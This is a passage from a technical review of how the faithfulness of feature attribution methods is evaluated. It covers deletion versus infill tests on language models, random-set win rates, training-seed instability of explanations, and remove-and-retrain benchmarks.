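Researchers can also tell a chat model that words may have been removed. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) replaced words with "[REDACTED]" and warned the model in the prompt that the text might contain redactions. The warning seems harmless, since it barely changed Llama2-70B's accuracy on complete texts. But this doesn't show that the model treats a redacted word as absent, because it could still infer what kind of word someone would want to hide.

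### The random-set test

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the operation matters for autoregressive models. Their test keeps the words that an attribution method ranks highest, normally the top 20%, and applies the operation to all the others. Let $r$ be the set of kept words, $s(x)$ the model's score for its prediction on the full text, $s(x_o^r)$ the score after operation $o$, and $s(\varnothing)$ the score with no text at all. The normalised score retention is

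$$\text{NSR}(r)=\frac{s(x_o^{r})-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

The score is 1 if the kept words preserve the whole prediction and 0 if they do no better than an empty input. Subtracting $s(\varnothing)$ matters because a model may give "positive" a higher probability even when the input is empty.

In one example, a model scores the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 for "positive", compared with 0.50 for an empty input. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". The evaluator then either deletes the other words or uses retrieval infill, which replaces them with words from other examples in the dataset. The replacements exclude words on a list of those that give away the label.

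| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting text | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score for "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Random sets beaten | 92% | 68% |

For deletion, the retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. To judge whether that is good, Basu and Chakraborty draw 50 random sets with the same number of words and compute the retention of each. The win rate is the share of these sets that the attribution beats. They call an attribution faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and anti-faithful below 50%.

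The test also gives a p-value, which is one plus the number of random sets that match or beat the attribution, all divided by 51. Beating 46 of the 50 sets gives 5/51, or 0.098, which is barely below the paper's threshold of 0.10 even before any correction for multiple testing. An attribution can hardly do better on a text this short, because five words form only ten pairs. About five of the 50 random draws will be the pair "gorgeous" and "seductive" itself, and these ties count against the attribution.

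### Seven models, two operations

Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples from each of four English datasets. SST-2 contains short film-review sentences, IMDB contains long reviews, and AG News contains news items to sort by topic. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. These are the win rates for attention, with deletion first and infill second:

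| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | **60.6 / 52.4** | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | **57.0 / 51.1** |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | **86.4 / 42.6** | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Mistral (7B) | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
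| DeepSeek (7B) | **62.2 / 53.9** | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53.2 / 51.5 | **52.5 / 75.3** | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |

In the five bold cases, switching between deletion and infill moves the win rate across 55%, the paper's threshold for positive evidence. Most of the 28 gaps are small, and half are below about three points. The large gaps are all in Llama models. On e-SNLI, attention in Llama 3.2 has one of the best results in the table with deletion, but does worse than random words with infill. Three of the five crossings involve gaps of only 6 to 8 points. The paper's confidence intervals extend up to 5.5 points on either side of a win rate, so some of these three crossings might disappear with new examples.

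For Llama 3.2, switching from deletion to infill also reverses the ranking of attention and the gradient. The gradient's win rate on e-SNLI hardly changes, from 83.7% with deletion to 83.4% with infill, so attention leads by 3 percentage points with deletion and trails by 41 with infill.

Text length may affect whether deletion or infill gives the higher win rate. Deletion did so in 14 of 21 cases on the three datasets with short texts, while infill did so in four of seven on the long IMDB reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, whereas infill at least preserves its length. The evidence that length matters is thin, because most of the reversal on IMDB comes from the two Llama models and the datasets differ in much more than length. Shortening the IMDB reviews would be a better test.

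With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%. Fourteen of these used the gradient. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", for example, the gradient in Llama 3.1 ranked "a" first and ignored the adjectives. A score without a random control would not have revealed the problem. However, nine of the 18 win rates are between 45% and 49.6%, too close to chance to show that the attributions are worse than random.

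Replacing words with a mask token gave far lower win rates than deleting them. In a check on 100 SST-2 examples with GPT-2, attention won 59.8% of comparisons with deletion but only 12.9% with a token for unknown words. Basu and Chakraborty concluded that masking produces degenerate outputs in autoregressive models and left it out of the main comparison.

### Other languages and other shares of words

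They repeated the test on sentiment datasets in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. Of the 39 cases with results for both operations, nine cross the 55% line, a slightly higher share than in English. The win rates also vary widely. With deletion in French, attention beat random words 15.8% of the time in GPT-2 and 80.8% of the time in Llama 3.1.

Each language had its own dataset, so the poor results for explanations of GPT-2 in French could come from the dataset rather than the language. To separate the two effects, Basu and Chakraborty translated 200 English SST-2 sentences into French and German.

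| GPT-2, attention | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Original datasets | 15.8% | 52.4% |
| Translated SST-2 | 37.6% | 34.1% |

German leads by 36.6 points on the original datasets but trails by 3.5 points on the translations, so the large gap comes mostly from the texts. Language or translation quality may still matter, because SST-2 in English gave 60.6%.

The share of words kept can also change the ranking. For GPT-2 on German text, the gradient leads when the evaluator keeps a tenth of the words, and attention leads by a wide margin when the evaluator keeps half:

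| Share kept | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47.2 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| Gradient | 54.5 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 42.0 |

The same experiment casts doubt on the French result. At a share of 20%, attention in GPT-2 has a win rate of 49.0% on French text in this experiment, but 15.8% in the main results for what appears to be the same setting. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is larger than all but one of the gaps between operations on English text.

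The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. On SST-2 with GPT-2, attention scored 10.7 points higher than the gradient with one prompt and 11.8 points lower with another. GPT-2 classified only 52% and 59% of the sentences correctly with these prompts, so some of the attributions explain predictions that are little better than guesses.

### Letting another model rewrite the text

Deletion and infill both leave broken sentences. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to avoid this with an editor, a second language model that fills gaps with fluent text. They made three editors by training Pythia and GPT-J models to restore masked texts, given the correct label.

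The evaluator masks the top-ranked 10% of tokens and has the editor fill them in so that the text fits a different label. In a positive review, the editor might replace "superb" with "wooden". If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, the evaluator masks another 10%, up to half the text. The best attribution method changes the prediction with the fewest masked tokens.

They tested six attribution methods on two versions of Gemma-2b. One was fine-tuned for each dataset, and the other was a general instruction-tuned model that answered from a prompt. For each model, they counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of a set of 200 original sentences. The table gives the range across the six methods on SST-2.

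| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Three editors | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Attention mask | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |

Deletion could distort a ranking of attribution methods on the instruction-tuned model, because it produces strange text much more often for some methods than for others. Deleting the tokens chosen by one gradient method produced strange text 20% of the time, compared with 84% for another.

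Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh then ranked the attribution methods under all seven replacements (the three editors and the four simpler operations). On the fine-tuned model, all seven gave similar rankings. On the instruction-tuned model, the three editors gave similar rankings, but the simpler operations' rankings correlated poorly with the editors' and with each other's. The choice of replacement therefore matters much more for a model that people use through prompts than for the fine-tuned classifier.

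The near-zero rates for the fine-tuned model may be misleading. Fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unnatural text, so its own probabilities may no longer indicate that a masked sentence is strange. The similar rankings are better evidence that the choice of removal operation mattered little for this model.

Because the editors work towards a chosen label, they may find a word that exploits a quirk of the classifier, a risk that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge. An editor can also insert "not" into a gap where the original word had no influence. The test then finds a place where an edit can change the answer, but the original answer may have depended on other words.

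### Larger models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tests attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B. Huang and Chan compute their scores by randomly replacing word embeddings with zeros, with probabilities that depend on the attributions. In an earlier version of this test, methods that produced higher attributions kept more words. On IMDB, the random control kept 80 words on average, compared with 8 for Value Zeroing, and had the second-best sufficiency score of eight methods. Huang and Chan rescale the attributions so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

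Huang and Chan also varied whether the model recomputes its attention weights after words are removed. These weights set how much each position draws on the others. A language model normally recomputes them when the input changes, but an evaluator can freeze them at their values for the complete text. On Llama-8B, switching from recomputed to frozen weights moved their own method, Grad-ELLM, from first to seventh of nine on the average comprehensiveness score, and Value Zeroing from eighth to first.

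Much of this reversal comes from BoolQ, a question-answering dataset. When the weights were recomputed, scores on BoolQ were several times as high as most of the others, so they dominated the average. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing would have ranked first in both versions, but Grad-ELLM would still have dropped from fourth to seventh.

On the 70B model, random attributions beat DeepLift, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients on average comprehensiveness, so a random control still matters for large models. Huang and Chan report only one version of the test at this size, so their results don't show whether removing words in another way would change the ranking.

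Other studies of large models also rely on a single kind of removal. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, deleted one sentence at a time from BoolQ prompts on eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two 70B Llama models. Attention weights in one open model typically explained less than 1% of the variation in another open model's response to deletion. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports the same ranking of attribution methods across several model families, but again with only one kind of removal. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on the deletion operation and advises comparing methods under identical conditions. Identical conditions make the comparison fair, but the methods could still rank differently under another operation.

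ICE also includes a preliminary test on larger models that removes whole steps from their written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores with win rates against random steps in 120 combinations of model, task and score. The verdicts differed in 53. In 49 of these, the raw score looked good but the win rate did not exceed the threshold. For example, Llama-70B had a comprehensiveness of 0.96 on AG News but a win rate of only 36%, because removing random steps did similar damage.

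The size of the removed unit can also affect scores. Basu and Chakraborty tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B on 50 mathematics problems. Necessity was 0.13 when they removed tokens and 0.80 when they removed whole steps.

### When two operations agree

Basu and Chakraborty advise evaluators to use at least two operations and to treat agreement between them as strong evidence. Agreement is weaker evidence if the operations make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all attributions are good, and the test using each operation passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An attribution that passes one test has an 80% chance of being good. Passing both raises that chance to 94% if the tests' errors are independent, but leaves it at 80% if the tests are always wrong about the same attributions.

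Deletion and infill in ICE both keep the same fifth of the words, compare them with scattered random words, and usually destroy the grammar of the rest. An attribution method that tends to pick neighbouring words could score higher under both, because a surviving phrase such as "very little plot" is easier to read than three isolated words. The two scores would then agree even if the model had not relied on that phrase.

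Basu and Chakraborty offer some validation of the win rates. In four reviews where the gradient ranked a function word above the sentiment words, both operations gave a win rate of 0%. In two cases that they consider faithful, both gave more than 77%. But they consider these two cases faithful because the win rates are high, which is circular. The four failures are classed as failures by human judgement about which words should matter, and ICE found no detectable correlation between win rates and human rationales on e-SNLI. Planting a known shortcut word, as Sarpong and Commey describe, would be a more independent check.

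Agreement among the three editors has a similar limitation, because all three learned the same task in the same way. *GRAIL* (2026), a study of time series, shows how better generators can weaken such a comparison. It compares a replacement that keeps the data realistic with one that splices in other values. As the realistic generator learns more, its output becomes more like the spliced series. Measured faithfulness can then rise while the two operations lose the difference that was the reason for using both.

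Disagreement is easier to interpret, since at least one verdict must depend on the operation. Both tests can still be right, because deletion measures whether the kept words support the prediction on their own, while infill measures whether they still support it among unrelated words. A model could pass one and fail the other. Averaging hides this difference. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages all its results over deletion, attention masks and mask tokens. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, averaging the two win rates for attention would give 64.5%, which counts as faithful, even though attention did worse than random words under one of the two operations.

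## How much do explanations change when only the training seed changes?

Two copies of a classifier that differ only in their training seed may have different heatmaps for the same photograph and different faithfulness scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the cause. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently on other inputs. Arbitrary choices such as the seed then determine which of these models it returns.

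One study trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed, and tested them on ordinary photographs, corrupted versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a dataset of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
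| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Pixelation made the spread between seeds more than 20 times as wide, but brightness changes and ObjectNet widened it much less. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. Copies with equal accuracy could still give different answers, and two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones. A photograph with half its patches blacked out is also damaged, so a removal test may measure the model's output on the kind of image where the seed has the most influence.

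### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a table holds the same measurement in two columns, so that $x_1=x_2$ in every row, and the value to predict is that measurement. A linear model $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ predicts it perfectly whenever the two weights add up to 1. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i=-2\eta\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2-y)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $y$ is the correct value. Because $x_1=x_2$, both weights always change by the same amount. Training therefore corrects their sum but leaves the difference between them exactly as the seed set it.

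The table shows results for three seeds. Each deletion score is the mean of three readings for the input (1, 1), with removed features set to 0. Lower scores are better.

| Seed | Initial weights | Final weights | Score of the model's own attribution | Score of A's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | −0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

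All three models make identical predictions on every row that could occur. Gradient×Input gives the first column 0.8 in model A and 0.2 in model B. Both numbers are correct, because zeroing that column lowers A's output from 1 to 0.2 but B's only to 0.8. The best possible score also depends on the seed. Model C relies equally on both columns, so no ranking can score below 0.50 on it.

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but models can also rely on different features when those features are closely correlated. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are nearly interchangeable, so each model used a different variant from each cluster of correlated ones. The models did about equally well on British participants but varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models'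 performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

### Different attributions can both be right

Instability across seeds is not, by itself, evidence that an attribution method is unfaithful, because a method that gave models A and B the same numbers would be wrong about at least one of them. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) likewise treats inconsistent attributions as a sign that the models reach their predictions by different processes. It also proves that models with identical predictions can have arbitrarily different gradients.

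The instability can still matter to the people affected. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses both annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which tend to be strongly correlated. Over 20 retrainings, income might rank as the most important feature about half the time, and the reason the lender gives a rejected applicant would change with the ranking. Each explanation could be accurate about the model that made the decision, but the applicant could still object that the stated reason was an accident of training.

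*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the same library of concepts and the same representation of an absent feature in every training run. This makes attributions from different runs easier to compare, but the same concept could still have different weights in two runs.

One way to check whether two models really differ is to swap their attributions. If they do, each model's own attribution should score better on that model than the other's does, as A's attribution does in the table (0.40 on A, 0.60 on B). Jain and colleagues' vision transformer passed this check because its own explanation changed more predictions than an explanation from a copy trained with another seed.

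Attributions can also differ because the method itself is noisy. Caraker and colleagues checked this with small neural networks that classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, using KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that relies on random samples. They called a pair of features unstable if its order reversed in more than 10% of comparisons between runs. When they reran KernelSHAP 20 times on one network, 11% of the 435 pairs were unstable, compared with 87% across 20 networks trained with different seeds. With more background samples, the 11% fell to 4%.

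*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports a similar imbalance. Five recurrent networks trained on online-course data did not differ in performance, but their importance scores varied much more with the network's seed than with the explainer's. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that the model's seed generally caused more disagreement than the explainer's on two small tabular datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, but the explainer's seed caused more on two large ones. A small dataset leaves more room for different models, which would explain the result on the small datasets. On a large dataset, a change in the explanation after retraining may only be sampling noise from the explainer.

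### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Caraker and colleagues turn the case of duplicate features into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance in a model. They define three properties:

- A faithful ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is higher.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
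- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in some order, without ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce a model $f$ and a model $f'$ that order them differently:

$$\phi_j(f)>\phi_k(f)\quad\text{and}\quad \phi_k(f')>\phi_j(f')$$

No ranking can then be complete, stable and faithful at once. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. A stable ranking must also put $j$ first for $f'$, but a faithful ranking of $f'$ puts $k$ first. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

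The argument is short because it depends mostly on the assumption. They show that the assumption holds if swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Correlation alone does not guarantee this. In their tumour data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in 48% of comparisons between seeds. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and swapped in only 2%.

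"Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here than in a removal test. The ranking only has to match the attributions $\phi$, whether or not they describe the model correctly. The theorem would also apply to a poor attribution method whose attributions changed order between seeds.

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, averages the attributions of many retrained models and reports a tie when two features are interchangeable. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what the deployed model does. In the example above, averaging the attributions of A and B gives each column 0.5, which is wrong for both models.

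DASH also needs more models on real data than on artificial data. With 25 models per average, reversals fell below 1% on artificial data, but on real data the perimeter and area still swapped order in 30% of comparisons. At 50 models the rate was zero, but the experiment had only 50 models in total. If each average used different models from that pool, every average of 50 contained the same models and no reversal was possible.

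### The 50-seed test

To measure instability on real data, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on the same 569 tumour samples with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. In the first version, each seed also split the samples differently into training and test data, and 162 of the 435 feature pairs (37%) were unstable. They then fixed the training and test data and changed only the seed, which determined the random 80% of rows each tree used. The number of unstable pairs fell to 102 (23%).

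They attribute the difference to the changing test set. But a new split also changes the training data, so some of the extra instability may come from training the models on different patients. The 23% is the better estimate of the seed's effect, but it comes from one small dataset and one training setup. If each tree uses all the rows, this kind of model can be identical for every seed.

How much explanations change also depends on the attribution method. In another comparison on the tumour data, 41% of the pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time and measures how much accuracy drops.

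### Which random choices matter?

A training seed usually controls several things at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three of them: the initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained pools of 100 models in which only one of the three varied, and another pool in which all three varied. They then compared attributions between pairs of near-optimal models that predicted the same class for the same input.

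On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally produced the least agreement about which features were most important. On two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the three sources of randomness differed less in their effects on agreement. Changing the initial weights often left fewer models close to the best accuracy, but those models disagreed more in their predictions, so a large number of near-optimal models did not imply low agreement. An experiment that starts every run from the same weights and reshuffles only the data could therefore underestimate how much a full retraining changes explanations.

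In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 from the same starting weights with nine seeds. They trained it to recognise a speaker's gender, a speaker's identity, or the content of a spoken command, and accuracy was at least 99% on every task. For each pair of runs, they measured the overlap between the top 20% of features, which would be about 0.2 for two random rankings.

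The overlap between explanations from different seeds was mostly below 0.6. Integrated Gradients generally had the highest overlap, while LIME was often barely above chance when applied to 10-millisecond slices. Adding up the attributions within each word did not raise the overlap much. When the perturbation methods removed whole words at a time, the overlap became much higher on the spoken commands, but not consistently on gender or identity.

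Shen and colleagues treat low agreement as a fault in the attribution methods because they assume that fine-tuned copies with the same starting point and near-perfect accuracy rely on comparable features. Their own explanation of the results weakens this assumption. A command depends on a few specific words, so the copies have little room to differ. Clues to a speaker's gender run through the whole recording, so two copies could rely on different ones. If they do, a faithful method should give different explanations for the two copies. The paper distinguishes reliability, meaning that repeated measurements agree, from validity, meaning that the measurements are correct, and tests only reliability.

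*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) obtained stable results by comparing attributions more coarsely. Its method, OSCAR, checks whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. OSCAR divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the whole test set. It then correlates this ranking with that of a second model trained to predict sex. A high correlation suggests that the first classifier uses the same regions as the second. The correlations were stable across training seeds on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans.

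Duplicate features may explain why attributions to larger units vary less between seeds. In the table of three seeds, the first column's attribution ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, but the two columns always sum to 1. If redundant pixels lie in the same region, a new seed can move importance between them without changing the region's rank. Taking the median over many images removes further variation. OSCAR's stability is therefore weak evidence that one patient's heatmap would stay similar after retraining, and the correlation could be stable even if the heatmaps are unfaithful.

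### How the seed enters the score

A faithfulness score can depend on the seed even when the attribution stays the same. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A removal test replaces the word with the mask token, which never appears in this training data, so the model's output for that token depends largely on its initial weights and training settings. Suppose that models trained with two different seeds both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.8. Replacing the word then lowers the probability by 0.45 in the first model and 0.15 in the second. The attribution cannot have caused this difference, because there is only one word to rank.

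Longer texts with most of their words removed raise a milder form of the same problem. Hase and colleagues accept that the drop is real for any particular trained model. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while here it partly reflects random numbers drawn before training. In the duplicate-column example, the split between 0.8 and 0.2 correctly describes model A, but it comes from those random numbers.

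Their remedy is to also train on texts with words removed. For each dataset, they trained ten BERT models normally and ten with these texts added, then scored explanations on 500 test examples. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average, but the explanation scores changed a lot. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 (on a scale where 100 is a drop in probability of 1).

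The change in training also reversed a ranking on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The ranking compared LIME with Anchors, which looks for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction. With ordinary training, Anchors had a better (lower) sufficiency score than LIME, 11.9 against 20.0. With the added texts, Anchors scored 31.0 and LIME 27.1. Both gaps are large compared with the reported uncertainty.

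These results show that scores depend heavily on how a model learned to handle incomplete text, but they don't isolate the seed's effect. The confidence intervals reflect the choice of both examples and seed. If the added texts reduced the seed's influence, the intervals should narrow. For LIME's comprehensiveness, they narrowed on all five datasets in the main results, but the scores also fell, and the intervals narrowed relative to the scores on only two datasets.

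### Faithfulness scores across seeds

Measuring the seed's effect on a score directly requires several trained copies of one architecture and the same test on each. Duan and colleagues' checkpoints do not meet this requirement, because they come from a single run. For tests that score the trained model itself, there appear to be only three studies with several copies. One is Hase and colleagues' experiment with ten seeds. Another is a 2022 study by Watson and colleagues, which, according to Apicella and colleagues, computed infidelity for models that differed in training settings, including their initial weights and data order. (Recursive ROAR, a retraining test, comes with intervals from five seeds.)

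The third, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, gives the clearest figures. It reports deletion scores for four architectures, each trained on the wafer maps with three seeds and tested with one attribution method.

| Architecture | Attribution method | Mean deletion score (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 0.211 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.432 |
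| ResNet18 with added attention | Grad-CAM | 0.495 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.525 |

The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.02 for every architecture, and all three seeds ranked the architectures in the same order. ViT-Tiny's lead is more than ten times that spread. The gap of 0.030 between the last two is much less certain, since three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. One seed produced a degenerate starting point for Swin-Tiny, and the researchers replaced it. Replacing it is reasonable if the aim is to compare working models, but it leaves out the seed with the largest effect.

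The small spread suggests that averages over about 200 images per seed are stable across seeds, but it is weaker evidence about the score of a single image. The three-seed comparison also can't show whether a new seed would reverse the ranking of two attribution methods on the same network, because it tested only one method per architecture. None of the three studies appears to report such a ranking for each seed.

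## What can a retrained model say about the original one?

ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses the out-of-distribution problem in deletion tests by training a new classifier on the altered images, so that training and test inputs match. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on complete photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and most of the first network's fall in accuracy came from unfamiliar input.

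To score an attribution method, they computed its heatmap for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. They then trained a ResNet-50 from random initial weights on the altered images. A method scored better if the network's test accuracy was lower. They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. Running both tests at all five percentages for 18 methods and variants on three datasets produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four GPUs to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

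The table shows some of the ImageNet results. Both columns are for images that keep a tenth of their pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy with top 90% removed (low is good) | Accuracy with only top 10% kept (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | **10.4%** | 53.4% |
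| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| Random control | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | **71.0%** |

The removal column became the well-known result. Three standard methods did worse than random pixels, while VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better. The pattern was similar on photographs of food and birds. (Guided Backprop did beat random pixels slightly when only 10% of the image was removed.)

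Hooker and colleagues put less weight on the keeping test because it separated the methods less, but in this table it exactly reverses all seven rankings. On the bird photographs the reversal was only partial. VarGrad's top pixels beat random ones there, but Integrated Gradients still did better than VarGrad when the pixels were kept and worse when they were removed. Retraining therefore does not settle which removal order to trust.

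### Is an average over models what a comparison needs?

ROAR measures the accuracy of networks trained on images without the removed pixels, so its score describes an architecture and a task. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that these are not the networks that produced the heatmaps. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This inference is reasonable when the original is accurate, because if similar networks cannot do well without a set of pixels, an accurate one must have used some of them. But it doesn't identify which of those pixels the original network used, and the set may cover 90% of the image.

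Retraining also has a broader defence, based on underspecification. Someone choosing an attribution method for future classifiers needs to know how it performs on average over training seeds, so results from one trained model would be too narrow.

The example of two identical columns, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in model A and the reverse in model B, is a useful test of this defence. If the evaluator removes either column and retrains, the new model gives the remaining column a weight of 1 and loses no accuracy. ROAR therefore gives the same score to a method that reports both models correctly and a method that swaps their attributions. An ordinary deletion test averaged over A and B gives the two methods different scores, 0.40 and 0.60. Averaging over models is a sensible aim, but ROAR averages over models that have adapted to the removal.

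The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR has a similar problem. Each example has 16 features:

$$x_j = 0.1\,a_j z + d_j\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_j$ is feature $j$, $z$ is the signal, $\eta$ is noise shared by the features, and $\epsilon$ is a little extra noise. The label is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights $a_j$ and $d_j$ are fixed, and $a_j$ is nonzero for only four features, so only those four contain the signal. Hooker and colleagues consider a ranking the worst possible if it removes the other 12 features first. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly lowers accuracy, which they count as a failure of the deletion test. With retraining, accuracy holds until all 12 are gone.

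A linear model can use those 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four, so it will usually give the 12 non-negligible weight. Deleting them therefore harms that model's predictions. The deletion test may correctly identify which features the model uses, while ROAR correctly identifies which features contain the signal.

The five training runs also cover only part of the variation between networks with the same architecture, because Hooker and colleagues computed all the heatmaps for each dataset from one stored network. Retrained accuracy varied little between runs, but they did not test how heatmaps from a second original network would have scored.

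### Recomputing the ranking after each removal

Redundancy can make a faithful attribution look bad under ROAR. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The movie is great. I really liked it" as positive because of the word "great". A faithful method ranks "great" first, the evaluator masks it, and the retrained classifier uses "liked" instead. Accuracy stays high, so the method gets a poor score.

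Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) proposed Recursive ROAR to fix this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. The evaluator masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new model on the masked text, and computes new attributions from that model. These attributions determine which 10% to mask next, and the process repeats. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should identify "liked" as important.

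They summarise the result as a relative area between curves, or RACU. Let $r_i$ be the share of tokens masked at reading $i$ of $I$, $p_i$ the model's performance under the attribution method, and $b_i$ its performance with random masking:

$$\text{RACU}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\frac12(r_{i+1}-r_i)(\Delta p_i+\Delta p_{i+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\frac12(r_{i+1}-r_i)(\Delta b_i+\Delta b_{i+1})},\qquad \Delta p_i=b_i-p_i,\quad \Delta b_i=b_i-b_I$$

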